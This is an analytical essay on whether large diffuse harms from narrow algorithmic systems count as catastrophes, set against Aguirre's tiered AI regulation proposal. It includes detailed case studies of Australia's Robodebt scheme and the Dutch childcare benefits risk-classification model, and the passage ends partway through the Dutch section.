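# Whether large diffuse harms from narrow algorithmic systems count as catastrophes

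## The claim that narrow systems have caused no catastrophe

Narrow systems are computer programs that do one kind of task, such as matching income records, scoring benefit applications, ranking posts in a feed or steering a car. The term covers both programs that learn from data and programs that only follow rules written by people. Governments, banks, employers and internet companies have relied on such software for years, mostly without much public attention, and some of it has done a great deal of damage. In Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, authorities wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people.

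A diffuse harm is spread over many people, a long time or several institutions, so no single event contains most of it. In an air crash, by contrast, most of the harm occurs in one place at one time. Whether diffuse harms count as catastrophes matters for some proposals for AI law, which would stop or tightly restrict AI that is general, highly capable and able to act alone, but leave narrower systems under milder rules. If narrow systems have never caused a catastrophe, that is a reason for the milder rules; otherwise, those rules need a different justification.

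### Aguirre's three-property test

Anthony Aguirre (2025) details one such proposal in *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre is a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He judges an AI system by three properties: autonomy (how independently it acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it covers) and intelligence (how competent it is at cognitive tasks). He argues that the most acute dangers come from systems that are high in all three.

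He also gives a rough threshold for "high". A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it performs tasks nobody deliberately trained it for and has a significant ability to learn new ones. To have strong intelligence, it must match human experts at the tasks it does best.

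Of the three properties of autonomy, generality and intelligence, Aguirre counts GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, as strong only in generality. He lists MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as both general and intelligent. He considers the self-driving car autonomous but narrow, so it also lacks only one of the three. In March 2025 he could name no existing system with all three. He instead describes a hypothetical system that runs much of a research hospital, reading all incoming patient data, designing treatments, managing clinical trials and scheduling the staff, at or above the level of the hospital's best specialists.

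How much a developer must do then depends on the combination of properties. Several requirements involve a safety case, a documented argument that a system's risk stays below some limit.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case for national authorities to approve |
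| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus controllability, a non-removable off-switch and other specifications |
| RT-4 | Also above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Ban, unless an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

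So the flat ban in this scheme applies to computing power above the caps. A system under the caps but strong in all three properties would need guarantees that, according to Aguirre, nobody can yet provide for full AGI, so in practice it is also prohibited for now.

Aguirre's category of narrow AI is smaller than the category of narrow systems. For him, AI learns from data or experience, so he excludes programs that execute fixed instructions, however many people they affect. Narrow AI is AI that developers train for one task or a small set of tasks, and he counts the algorithms behind news feeds among its everyday uses. But he also likens narrow AI to conventional software in its predictability and range of operation. If that comparison holds, the record of conventional software is relevant too, and several of the programs that did the most damage to welfare claimants and employees did not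 learn from data.

### What the liability rule would spare

Regulation of this kind needs agencies and legislation, and Aguirre expects both to be slow, so he wants legislatures to begin with liability. He would make developers and operators of highly autonomous, general and capable AI strictly liable, so that people harmed by it would not have to prove fault, as they must under ordinary fault-based rules. Liability would also be joint and several, meaning that all the responsible parties would be liable and would have to settle the shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre cites the transport of explosives, poisons and other hazardous materials as a precedent.

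A safe harbor is a rule that spares a class of systems from a prohibition or from strict liability. Aguirre offers five:

- systems that use little computing power, under a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps in the table;
- weak systems, roughly those below human expert level at their intended tasks;
- narrow systems, with a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks for which the developer specifically designed and trained them;
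- passive systems, which even after modest modification can do very little without direct human involvement;
- systems with a guarantee of safety, security and controllability, either by proof or by an analysis that finds negligible expected harm.

Narrowness alone can be enough for a system to keep its safe harbor, however skilled it is and however independently it acts, which is why the self-driving car escapes the enhanced liability. A feed algorithm should also qualify because it is narrow, whether or not it is strongly autonomous. Its autonomy is debatable, since it chooses what millions of people see with nobody checking each choice, but does no many-step tasks. The number of people a system affects is not one of the conditions.

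Inside the safe harbor, liability reverts to the ordinary fault-based kind, so victims can still sue, and sector rules such as those for cars stay in force. To qualify, the developer has to prepare a safety case and have an agency or an accredited auditor approve it, except under the computing-power exemption, which requires only credible estimates. As regulation arrives, the safe harbors for weak, narrow and passive systems would become lighter regulatory regimes.

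Aguirre accepts that narrow tools can cause harm. He writes that a tool is not inherently safe, merely not inherently unsafe, and contrasts a chainsaw with a pet tiger. He says systems with two of the properties carry higher risk and "will require major efforts to manage", and he warns that greatly increasing one property tends to raise the others. He adds in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, so he allows a dangerous use to override a reassuring design.

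He is blunter about feeds in the chapter *Engineering the future*, where he calls the use of AI for personalized persuasion, attention capture and manipulation "a significant threat". He notes that addictive feed algorithms already use AI heavily, and says that society's failure to control this so far "does not bode well". He also blames AI for steering people toward polarizing content. He worries about automation where it does not belong, such as in judicial matters and life-and-death decisions, and would address it by applying and extending existing law. Yet he considers tools of today's power "probably manageable if there is will and coordination". His case for leniency is therefore that people can govern these systems as they govern other powerful technologies, not that the systems have caused no harm.

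### The argument from a clean record

The clean record gives a simpler argument for the same leniency:

1. Narrow systems are in wide use, including in decisions that matter a great deal to people.
2. No narrow system has caused a catastrophe.
3. So a lenient rule for narrow systems is reasonable.

The argument includes Premise 1 because a record without disasters is weak evidence of safety if hardly anyone uses the technology. If something has run *n* times without a disaster, a statistical rule of thumb puts the chance of disaster per run below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. (This comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*.) Three thousand runs without a disaster would put the chance under one in a thousand. The rule assumes that the runs are independent and equally risky. Real deployments are not independent, since agencies copy one another's methods and buy from the same suppliers,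 so the rule makes the technology look somewhat safer than the record justifies. Still, it shows that the argument needs both a large *n* and a count of zero disasters.

To reach its conclusion, the argument must also assume that the past is a fair guide to what narrow systems will do next, and that the risk of catastrophe should decide how strict a rule is. Someone could accept the argument's two premises and still want strict rules for a benefits algorithm because it treats people unlawfully.

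The argument in this form is a reconstruction, and no particular author has made it. Its parts appear in print, usually to support other conclusions.

It is easy to show that narrow systems are widely used. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* includes a count of about 50 applications of machine prediction in consequential decisions about people, most of which use simple, decades-old statistical methods. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, note that regulators were dealing with task-specific systems in employment, credit, housing and public benefits years before ChatGPT.

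Wang and colleagues also come nearest to premise 2. They write that general-purpose AI presents "a severe consequence that task-specific AI does not: risk of catastrophic harm". This is a claim about risk, not about what has happened so far, and it relies on a particular idea of catastrophe. Their examples are AI-assisted bioweapons and loss of control over advanced systems, scenarios for which they say there is little or no historical data. A welfare agency's debt-recovery program would not fit that description. They want regulators to look mainly at a system's uses and consequences, and they do not recommend leniency for task-specific systems, which they think offer a coherent basis for rules on due process, discrimination and privacy.

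In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, Arkoudas does argue from the track record to a conclusion about regulation. He writes that errors in conventional software have "wreaked havoc on a scale that dwarfs any damage caused by AI technology", and uses the comparison to oppose broad AI-specific regulation. But his argument is about AI in general and doesn't single out narrow systems. His evidence is also awkward for premise 2. Much conventional software does one kind of task, so if it has wreaked havoc on that scale, the record of narrow systems is clean only if it is limited to those that learn.

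Others reach the lenient conclusion, or something close to it, without relying on the historical record. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in a New York Times passage that Goforth (2025) reposted as *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, holds that specialized systems such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold and Waymo's driving software will not deceive or blackmail anyone, because their operating parameters are much narrower. The American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* argues that narrow AI raises no new regulatory issues, because regulation already limits objectives where that is desirable and the method makes little difference. The international agreement drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also leaves room for application-specific AI such as self-driving cars, although its Article I, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), forbids signatories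 to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. Since the agreement's stated aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction, its exemption for cars hardly needs a historical defense.

Not all sources share the lenient view. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concentrates on general-purpose AI but allows that narrow AI "can also be highly relevant from a risk and safety perspective". Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* goes further, arguing that expertise in one dangerous field, such as biology, is enough for a disaster. Yet it concedes that the harms visible so far, including lost work for translators and several suicides in which a chatbot may have played a part, have not reached the scale that usually dominates debates about catastrophic risk. So even people who reject the conclusion may see premise 2 as common ground. But the concession covers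 only the article's own examples, which do not include welfare debts or ethnic violence.

### Three questions in one premise

"No narrow system has caused a catastrophe" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

The severity of the harm is measured by counting deaths, money taken, homes and jobs lost, and the years before anyone put it right. Courts, public inquiries and researchers can establish much of this without using the word "catastrophe".

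Whether the harm was a catastrophe depends on the definition as well as the count, so people who agree on every figure in a case can still disagree. Some definitions require the deaths or losses to come from a single incident, which excludes diffuse harm however large the total. Others require disruption beyond what a community can manage with its own resources. Severity for the victim is not enough, since few people would call a self-driving car collision that kills one person a catastrophe.

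Attribution means deciding how much of a harm is due to the algorithm and how much to law, policy or people. A program may be present throughout a disaster and contribute little, or it may be the reason a bad policy reached hundreds of thousands of people before anyone objected. Telling these cases apart requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the program. Attribution is the hardest of the three to do well because the parties involved have an interest in shifting blame, officials and executives to the software and vendors to others.

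A single case refutes premise 2 only if the harm was a catastrophe and a narrow system caused it. A defender of the premise can therefore accept that thousands of people suffered terribly but deny that this was a catastrophe, or accept that it was a catastrophe but argue that the ministers caused it, not the system.

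## Robodebt and Australia's unlawful welfare debts

Robodebt is the popular name for the automated scheme the Australian government used to calculate and collect supposed welfare overpayments between 2015 and 2019. Its software compared two records of a person's income and, where they differed, often calculated a debt by simple division. It was a narrow system but not narrow AI in Aguirre's sense, because it did not learn from data. The case is unusually well documented because a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, investigated it for most of a year and published a report of more than 990 pages in July 2023.

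### From a tax record to a debt

Under Australian law, a person's income support depends on what they actually earn in each fortnight, which recipients declare as they go. The tax office holds a different record, the total that each employer reports having paid, and this may cover a whole financial year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, checked the declarations against the employers' totals. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, described the procedure in an overview that Tasmanian Times reproduced in *Report* (2023):

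1. The department obtained the employers' figures for a recipient from the tax office.
2. Its software compared them with the income the recipient had declared.
3. If the two differed, the department sent a letter telling the recipient to go online and explain.
4. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given. This is income averaging.
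5. Wherever the averaged income was more than the recipient could earn before losing benefit, the software counted an overpayment. The department raised a debt for the total, to which it could add a 10% penalty.
6. The department took repayments out of current benefits. Former recipients had to agree to a repayment plan, and if they did not respond, the department could send debt collectors and seize their tax refunds.

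The department had matched the two records for years, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year its staff reviewed the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, then contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to supply more exact pay records, and the department could raise a debt only after that. Robodebt dropped these checks. The department now treated the tax-office figure as its main evidence of income and could act on it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. Averaging, which officers had formerly used in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement, now applied automatically unless the recipient supplied better information.

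The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, because the plan was to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Officers had formerly reviewed 20,000 cases a year, and at that rate the work would have taken 43 years. From September 2016 the department opened cases by sending out 20,000 notices a week.

Recipients now had to do the officers' work, and many never replied. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of the people contacted did. The department wrote to the addresses it had on file, but some debts were years old, and people had moved or no longer checked their online accounts. It left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website. Those who disputed the figure might need payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some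 employers had gone out of business or would not help.

Replying could also make things worse. Some people logged on and confirmed the employer's figure, which was correct as a total for the year, and nobody warned them that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

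The software also had ordinary faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. The department had postponed user testing of the screens until 2017, after the launch. But averaging would have produced false debts even if the software had worked perfectly.

### A worked example

Suppose a woman earns A$2,080 a fortnight for the first 10 fortnights of a financial year, a total of A$20,800, and then loses her job. She receives a benefit for the remaining 16 fortnights and truthfully declares that she has no earnings in that time. She is entitled to every payment, so she owes nothing.

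Her employer reports A$20,800 for the financial year, because employers did not have to give a more precise period. The software divides this evenly over 26 fortnights, assigning A$800 to each, including the 16 in which she had no work. It therefore records A$800 of undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefit.

The size of the false debt depends on the income test. If recipients can earn *F* dollars a fortnight before their benefit falls, and it then falls by *t* dollars for each further dollar earned, the false debt is 16 × *t* × (800 − *F*). Actual thresholds and rates varied between benefits and years. For illustration, a threshold of A$100 and a reduction of 50 cents per dollar give a debt of 16 × 0.5 × 700 = A$5,600. The 10% penalty raises it to A$6,160.

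If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, averaging would have put A$2,080 into each of the 10 working fortnights and nothing into the others, and there would have been no debt. A second woman might have earned A$800 in every fortnight of the year, drawn the benefit for the same 16 fortnights and declared nothing. Her debt would be real, but her employer would also report a yearly total of A$20,800, so no calculation from that total alone can show which of the two women was overpaid.

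Averaging is reliable only for someone whose pay was steady and whose job covered exactly the period the employer reported. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment on the first settlement with Robodebt's victims, Justice Murphy (2021) wrote that it should have been obvious to the officials in charge that many recipients have casual, part-time or intermittent work. An article at Austaxpolicy adds that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings, because the academic year does not coincide with the tax year.

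### How many people and how much money

Murphy also gives the firmest figures for the scheme's scale. The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them; the rest received unlawful demands but never paid. On average, the government claimed about A$4,070 per person and recovered about A$1,970 from each person who paid. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, repeated Murphy's figures when he approved a second settlement.

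Several other counts have been published. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford puts the number of people the government was repaying at more than 400,000. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* gives 443,000 people with debts, which may be an error for 433,000, since it reports about the same total amount of money. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the number of people affected at about 450,000.

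The larger figure of 526,000 is harder to explain. SBS reports that the scheme raised A$1.76 billion from around 526,000 recipients through about 794,000 debts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, also referred to more than 500,000 victims. Bill Shorten, then government services minister, spoke in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* of the 433,000 people identified in court and "tens of thousands of others". He thus acknowledged the gap of about 93,000 people but did not explain why both counts are reported with the same sum of money. The class in the first lawsuit was larger still, at some 648,000 people. According to Williams, McEwan and Carter (2021), in *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*, these people had received automated notices telling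 them to repay benefits.

The difference between 433,000 and 526,000 matters little for judging how severe the harm was. It matters more that some people with unlawful debts really had been overpaid, perhaps by a different amount. The court objected that averaging could not establish the overpayment. The A$1.763 billion is therefore the total of debts without a proper legal basis, and the part that people did not owe must be smaller by some unknown amount. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* overlooks this when it states that the scheme demanded that 526,000 Australians repay money they did not owe.

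Robodebt also cost the government more than it saved. The government had expected its 2015 package of welfare compliance measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The royal commission estimated that running and unwinding the scheme cost A$971.4 million against savings of A$406.2 million, a net loss of A$565.2 million. This estimate excludes the wider harm to the economy and society, which the commission considered real but did not try to measure.

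### Deaths

The commission heard from the mothers of Rhys Cauzzo, 28, and Jarrad Madgwick, 22. Both men had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts. The commission also knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from a letter about an income discrepancy in 2017. BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the commission found at least three known suicides and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind".

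The three deaths are a minimum. Beach went further in 2026 and wrote that there were many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt. He allowed the lawsuit to include a new group of claimants who had suffered a recognised psychiatric illness because someone in the original group had died. However, he was approving a settlement, so no trial had tested the individual cases.

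Services Australia, the agency that replaced the department, could not tell the commission how many people had killed themselves because of the scheme. Eureka Street quotes Holmes as finding it difficult to see how anyone could gather such a figure reliably. Someone could match notice recipients against the register of deaths, but that would count everyone who died after a notice, whatever the cause. Among several hundred thousand people followed for years, many would have died anyway.

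Counting only suicides does not solve the problem. Suppose that 12 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. In a group of 433,000, about 52 would die by suicide in a year even if nobody received a letter. If the actual number were 60, the scheme's contribution would be closer to 8 than to 60. The expected number might well be higher among people on benefits, since illness, disability and unemployment are common reasons for claiming them. A count of suicides also leaves out any attempted suicides, lasting illness and deaths among relatives.

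Estimating how many deaths the notices caused requires a comparison with similar people who received no notice. Because the notices went out in weekly batches, a researcher could compare the people contacted first with those contacted months later, as long as the order of the batches was unrelated to their health. This could estimate the number of extra deaths without identifying which deaths the notices caused. The commission instead relied on particular people's cases and their families' testimony, which can connect a death to a letter but cannot produce a total.

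Holmes described the scheme's ill effects as "varied, extensive, devastating and continuing", and staff were among those affected. One department employee told the commission that they had listened to several suicide attempts over the telephone and were later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

### The warnings from 2014 to 2019

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the law required officials to look at actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not be consistent with it. Policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, Human Services told two ministers, including future prime minister Scott Morrison, that the plan would need a change in the law. The Cabinet proposal drafted by early March did not mention averaging. It claimed that no legislation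 was necessary and, falsely, that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The commission found that Morrison had failed to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed, a finding he rejects.

Public warnings followed within months of the full launch in September 2016. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the responsible minister about the inaccurate averaging, the penalties and the debt collectors who arrived without warning. Newspapers reported demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. Holmes concluded that the scheme's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then.

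Ministers instead defended the scheme in the media, and their staff and officials kept answering complaints as if the method were sound. Alan Tudge, then the human services minister, wrote to Cauzzo's mother that the department had handled her son's case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively". The commission found that this was wrong and that the letter was misleading, according to AAP's *Minister officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*.

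The institutions that should have stopped the scheme had little effect, and one of them helped protect it. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated Robodebt and asked for the legal advice behind it. Social Services supplied a new opinion that cited no legislation or case law and said averaging was acceptable as a last resort. When he pressed for earlier advice, the department produced the 2014 opinion with an untrue explanation of why the concern it raised no longer applied. His April report criticised technical faults but called the debts accurate on the available information. Ministers cited the report against their critics for years.

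Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and a number of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those individual cases but continued the scheme. Its arrangements with Social Services required it to refer the rulings for a possible appeal, but it did not. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, few other recipients could learn of them.

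One such ruling reached Social Services in 2018, together with a critical article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member. The department asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice and in August received a draft stating that averaging was not permissible. The department neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. By then officials had heard the same objection from their own lawyers, tribunal members and an outside firm, so it is hard to argue that the software misled them.

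Only litigation ended the practice. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In March government lawyers advised that averaging tax data could not establish the debt. The department used other evidence to recalculate it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave essentially the same opinion, and the government settled a second case, brought by Deanna Amato. In November the court made an accompanying declaration that averaged tax data could not establish a debt, and a minister announced that the department would stop raising debts on that basis alone.

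### Refunds, settlements and findings of corruption

Recipients began a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected, on the day of the announcement, 19 November 2019. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on one of the lawsuit's claims, unjust enrichment, which concerns money a defendant had no right to keep. The government then agreed to refund what people had repaid on averaged debts and cancel the rest. It settled the lawsuit in November 2020, on the day set for trial.

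The settlement that Murphy approved in June 2021 added A$112 million, which was for interest and included legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Williams and colleagues note that almost a third of the group received no payment, and Money magazine reports that more than half of those paid got less than A$300.

At that stage the court had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. Murphy remarked that, between a stuff-up and a conspiracy, "one should usually choose a stuff up". Whiteford already disagreed with this kind of explanation. He thought Robodebt resembled a "policy fiasco" because its results were foreseeable from the start, but differed from other policy failures because it was intentional, not the result of mistakes in design or implementation. The royal commission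 then found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Gordon Legal, the law firm running the class action, used the new evidence to challenge the settlement in 2024.

Beach approved the replacement on 23 June 2026 and set aside the main orders of 2021. The claim now included misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which officials know they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to whether they are. The government must pay A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The company that financed the lawsuit receives A$35 million of the compensation, which leaves an average of roughly A$3,500 for each of about 125,000 registered claimants. They are fewer than a third of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. Any compensation left over returns to the government.

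Garbutt-Young puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That total matches the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it is a different measure from the commission's net loss figure of A$565.2 million.

Much of the money has yet to reach people. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Claimants who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes planned legislation to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits. The funder's share is in dispute, as Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

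The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of them about automated decisions, including those made by software that doesn't learn. The commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services, under which people could seek review of a decision and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms behind it. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems.

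In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to Australia's new National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

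## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros per family. From 2013 it used a risk-classification model, which scored benefit applications by their likelihood of error. Unlike Robodebt's software, the model learned from data, so it is narrow AI even in Aguirre's sense. But it did not itself set debts or cancel benefits, and much of the harm came from rules and investigations that did not involve the model.

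Accounts of the scandal often conflate the algorithm's role with that of officials, who applied the fraud label and had several ways of finding people to apply it to. Bouwmeester (2023), for example, writes in *System failure in the digital welfare state* that the authority's anti-fraud policy relied on a risk-detection algorithm that wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 recipients as deliberate frauds. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the best-known critique of the model, more carefully calls it a "small but important" aspect of the scandal.

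### How a small error became a large debt

The Netherlands introduced the benefit in 2005 for parents who work or study and send a child to registered childcare. At the time of Amnesty's report, it covered 33.3% of the fee for high-income families and up to 96% for low-income families. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the final entitlement afterwards, so parents may have to return part of the money. In an ordinary system of this kind, a family that received €500 too much owes €500.

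The Dutch authority applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a small defect could cost a family the whole benefit. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on the childcare contract was enough, and so was a late or incomplete payment of the parents' share of the fee. The authority could then reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future payments.

Suppose a single mother on a low income has a childcare bill of €12,000 for the year. The benefit covers 96% of this, or €11,520. She must pay the other €480, but she misreads an invoice and pays only €400. A proportionate rule would base her benefit on the €11,920 actually paid. Her benefit would then be €11,443, and she would have to repay €77. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she must repay the full €11,520.

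In general, if the yearly bill is *C*, the benefit covers a share *r* and the parent underpays by *s*, the proportionate debt is *r* × *s* and the all-or-nothing debt is *r* × *C*. The second is *C*/*s* times the first, here 150 times, so smaller mistakes led to more disproportionate debts. The rule also hit poor families hardest, because the benefit covered a larger share of their bills. A high-income family with the same bill and a 33.3% benefit would owe about €4,000.

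If an official had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, the authority recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without checking whether it was true. Parents with this finding could not repay in instalments. The authority had chosen the €3,000 threshold to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes a court case in The Hague involving a mother from whom the authority reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. It also deducted the debts from her rent and healthcare benefits. In 2017 it began seizing part of her wages, leaving her €1,359 a month out of a gross salary of about €3,718, and the seizures continued until 2022. She told the court that she had twice lost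 her home because of the debts, which the state did not dispute. She received €197,092 in compensation and said that all of it went on debts.

### Group investigations and the blacklist

Besides checking individual applications, the authority investigated groups of parents for organised fraud. Its staff treated a shared nationality, family ties or a common living environment as possible signs of a conspiracy. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Officials could find these applicants with a database query for that nationality, without a learning algorithm. Some of these investigations were called CAF investigations, after the team that ran them. In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families.

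The authority also had a financial reason to be harsh, because it had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself. Amnesty International points out that this rewarded officials for seizing money whether or not the accusation was correct. Parents who asked what was wrong with their paperwork often got no answer.

The blacklist was a separate system, the *Fraudesignaleringsvoorziening* (FSV), in which tax officials recorded signs that someone might be a risk. The tax authority switched it off in February 2020 after investigators found that it broke data protection law. People could end up on the list without a high score from the model. In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), Dienst Toeslagen, the benefits agency that was part of the tax authority during the scandal, compared 1,200 applications that the model had selected with 1,200 from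 other checks. Within a year of the check, its staff had entered 28 from the first group and 34 from the second on the blacklist.

### What the risk-classification model did

The state secretary for finance described the model to parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Staff built it in 2013 from risk indicators and thousands of past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The model gave more weight to indicators that statistically separated correct from incorrect applications well. It also calculated cut-off values, such as a distance from home to childcare above which errors were more common. The weights changed when staff updated the model with new examples.

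The first training examples came mainly from applications that officials had picked out for review. Later ones included applications that the model itself had selected, which gave it extra data on the kinds of people it already rated as high risk. The authority added some randomly chosen applications, which should have reduced this bias. But random selection could not correct the officials' judgments. They applied the rules strictly, and if they recorded a trivial defect as an error, the model learned to flag people whose applications were likely to have trivial defects.

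Income was one of the indicators for childcare benefit, along with existing benefit debts, single parenthood, the number of children and the type of childcare. Low income could also affect the score indirectly. The benefit is designed so that poor parents contribute the least, and a small contribution raised the score considerably because parents who paid little had more errors in the examples.

The model included a yes-or-no indicator for Dutch citizenship, and a "no" raised the score. The authority included it because of a recent fraud case involving Bulgarians and because staff thought applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. A deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator as early as 2013. Its weight fell as the model received more correct applications from non-Dutch parents, and the authority removed it from the childcare model in October 2018, after five years of use. Autoriteit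 Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, later ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the finance minister.

The indicator counted anyone with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, so it could not single out dual nationals, although Bouwmeester and others describe them as the algorithm's targets. Dual nationality may have mattered elsewhere, since the cabinet admitted that non-Dutch parents and those with dual citizenship were more likely to face investigation. Removing the citizenship question did not remove nationality completely. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the state secretary told parliament that staff had included another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, to estimate how long someone had been in the country.

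The model ran once a month, before the authority paid out, and gave every application a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials manually reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. Amnesty International writes that a parent's payments were suspended as soon as the application was selected. The Ministerie van Financiën gives a narrower account, in which new applicants waited, sometimes for months, while existing recipients still received the old amount but not an increase they had asked for.

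The reviewing officials did not know the score or why they had been given the case. They checked the application against the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. If the parent did not send them, or the authority failed to record them properly, the official could wrongly cut the benefit. Because officials did not know that an applicant was rated "high risk", the score could not sway them, but they also could not tell a parent why the authority had chosen her or notice that the reason was bad.

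Dutch law required the authority to send a reminder before stopping a benefit. Dienst Toeslagen reviewed 600 childcare files selected by the model and found that 221 parents had not replied fully, or at all, to a request for information. Officials had sent reminders to only 71 of them. In the comparison group, they had sent reminders to only 14 of 197 such parents. The model therefore did not cause this failure, though it helped determine which parents were harmed by it.

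The authority also shared the scores more widely than it first admitted. In December 2021 the government told parliament that the CAF investigations had not used the model. It corrected this in April 2022, because the team that assessed signs of fraud had received the scores and could pass them to CAF investigators. The accounting firm PwC concluded in 2023 that this wider use had not directly led to benefits being cut or stopped.

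### How many victims came through the model

Nobody knows how many people became victims because of the model. The closest official figure comes from an analysis published in January 2024 and summarised by Dienst Toeslagen. The model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. (The match with the estimate of 26,000 victims is a coincidence.) Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. Of the more than 80,000 people involved, about 5,500 were also recognised victims of the childcare benefits scandal.

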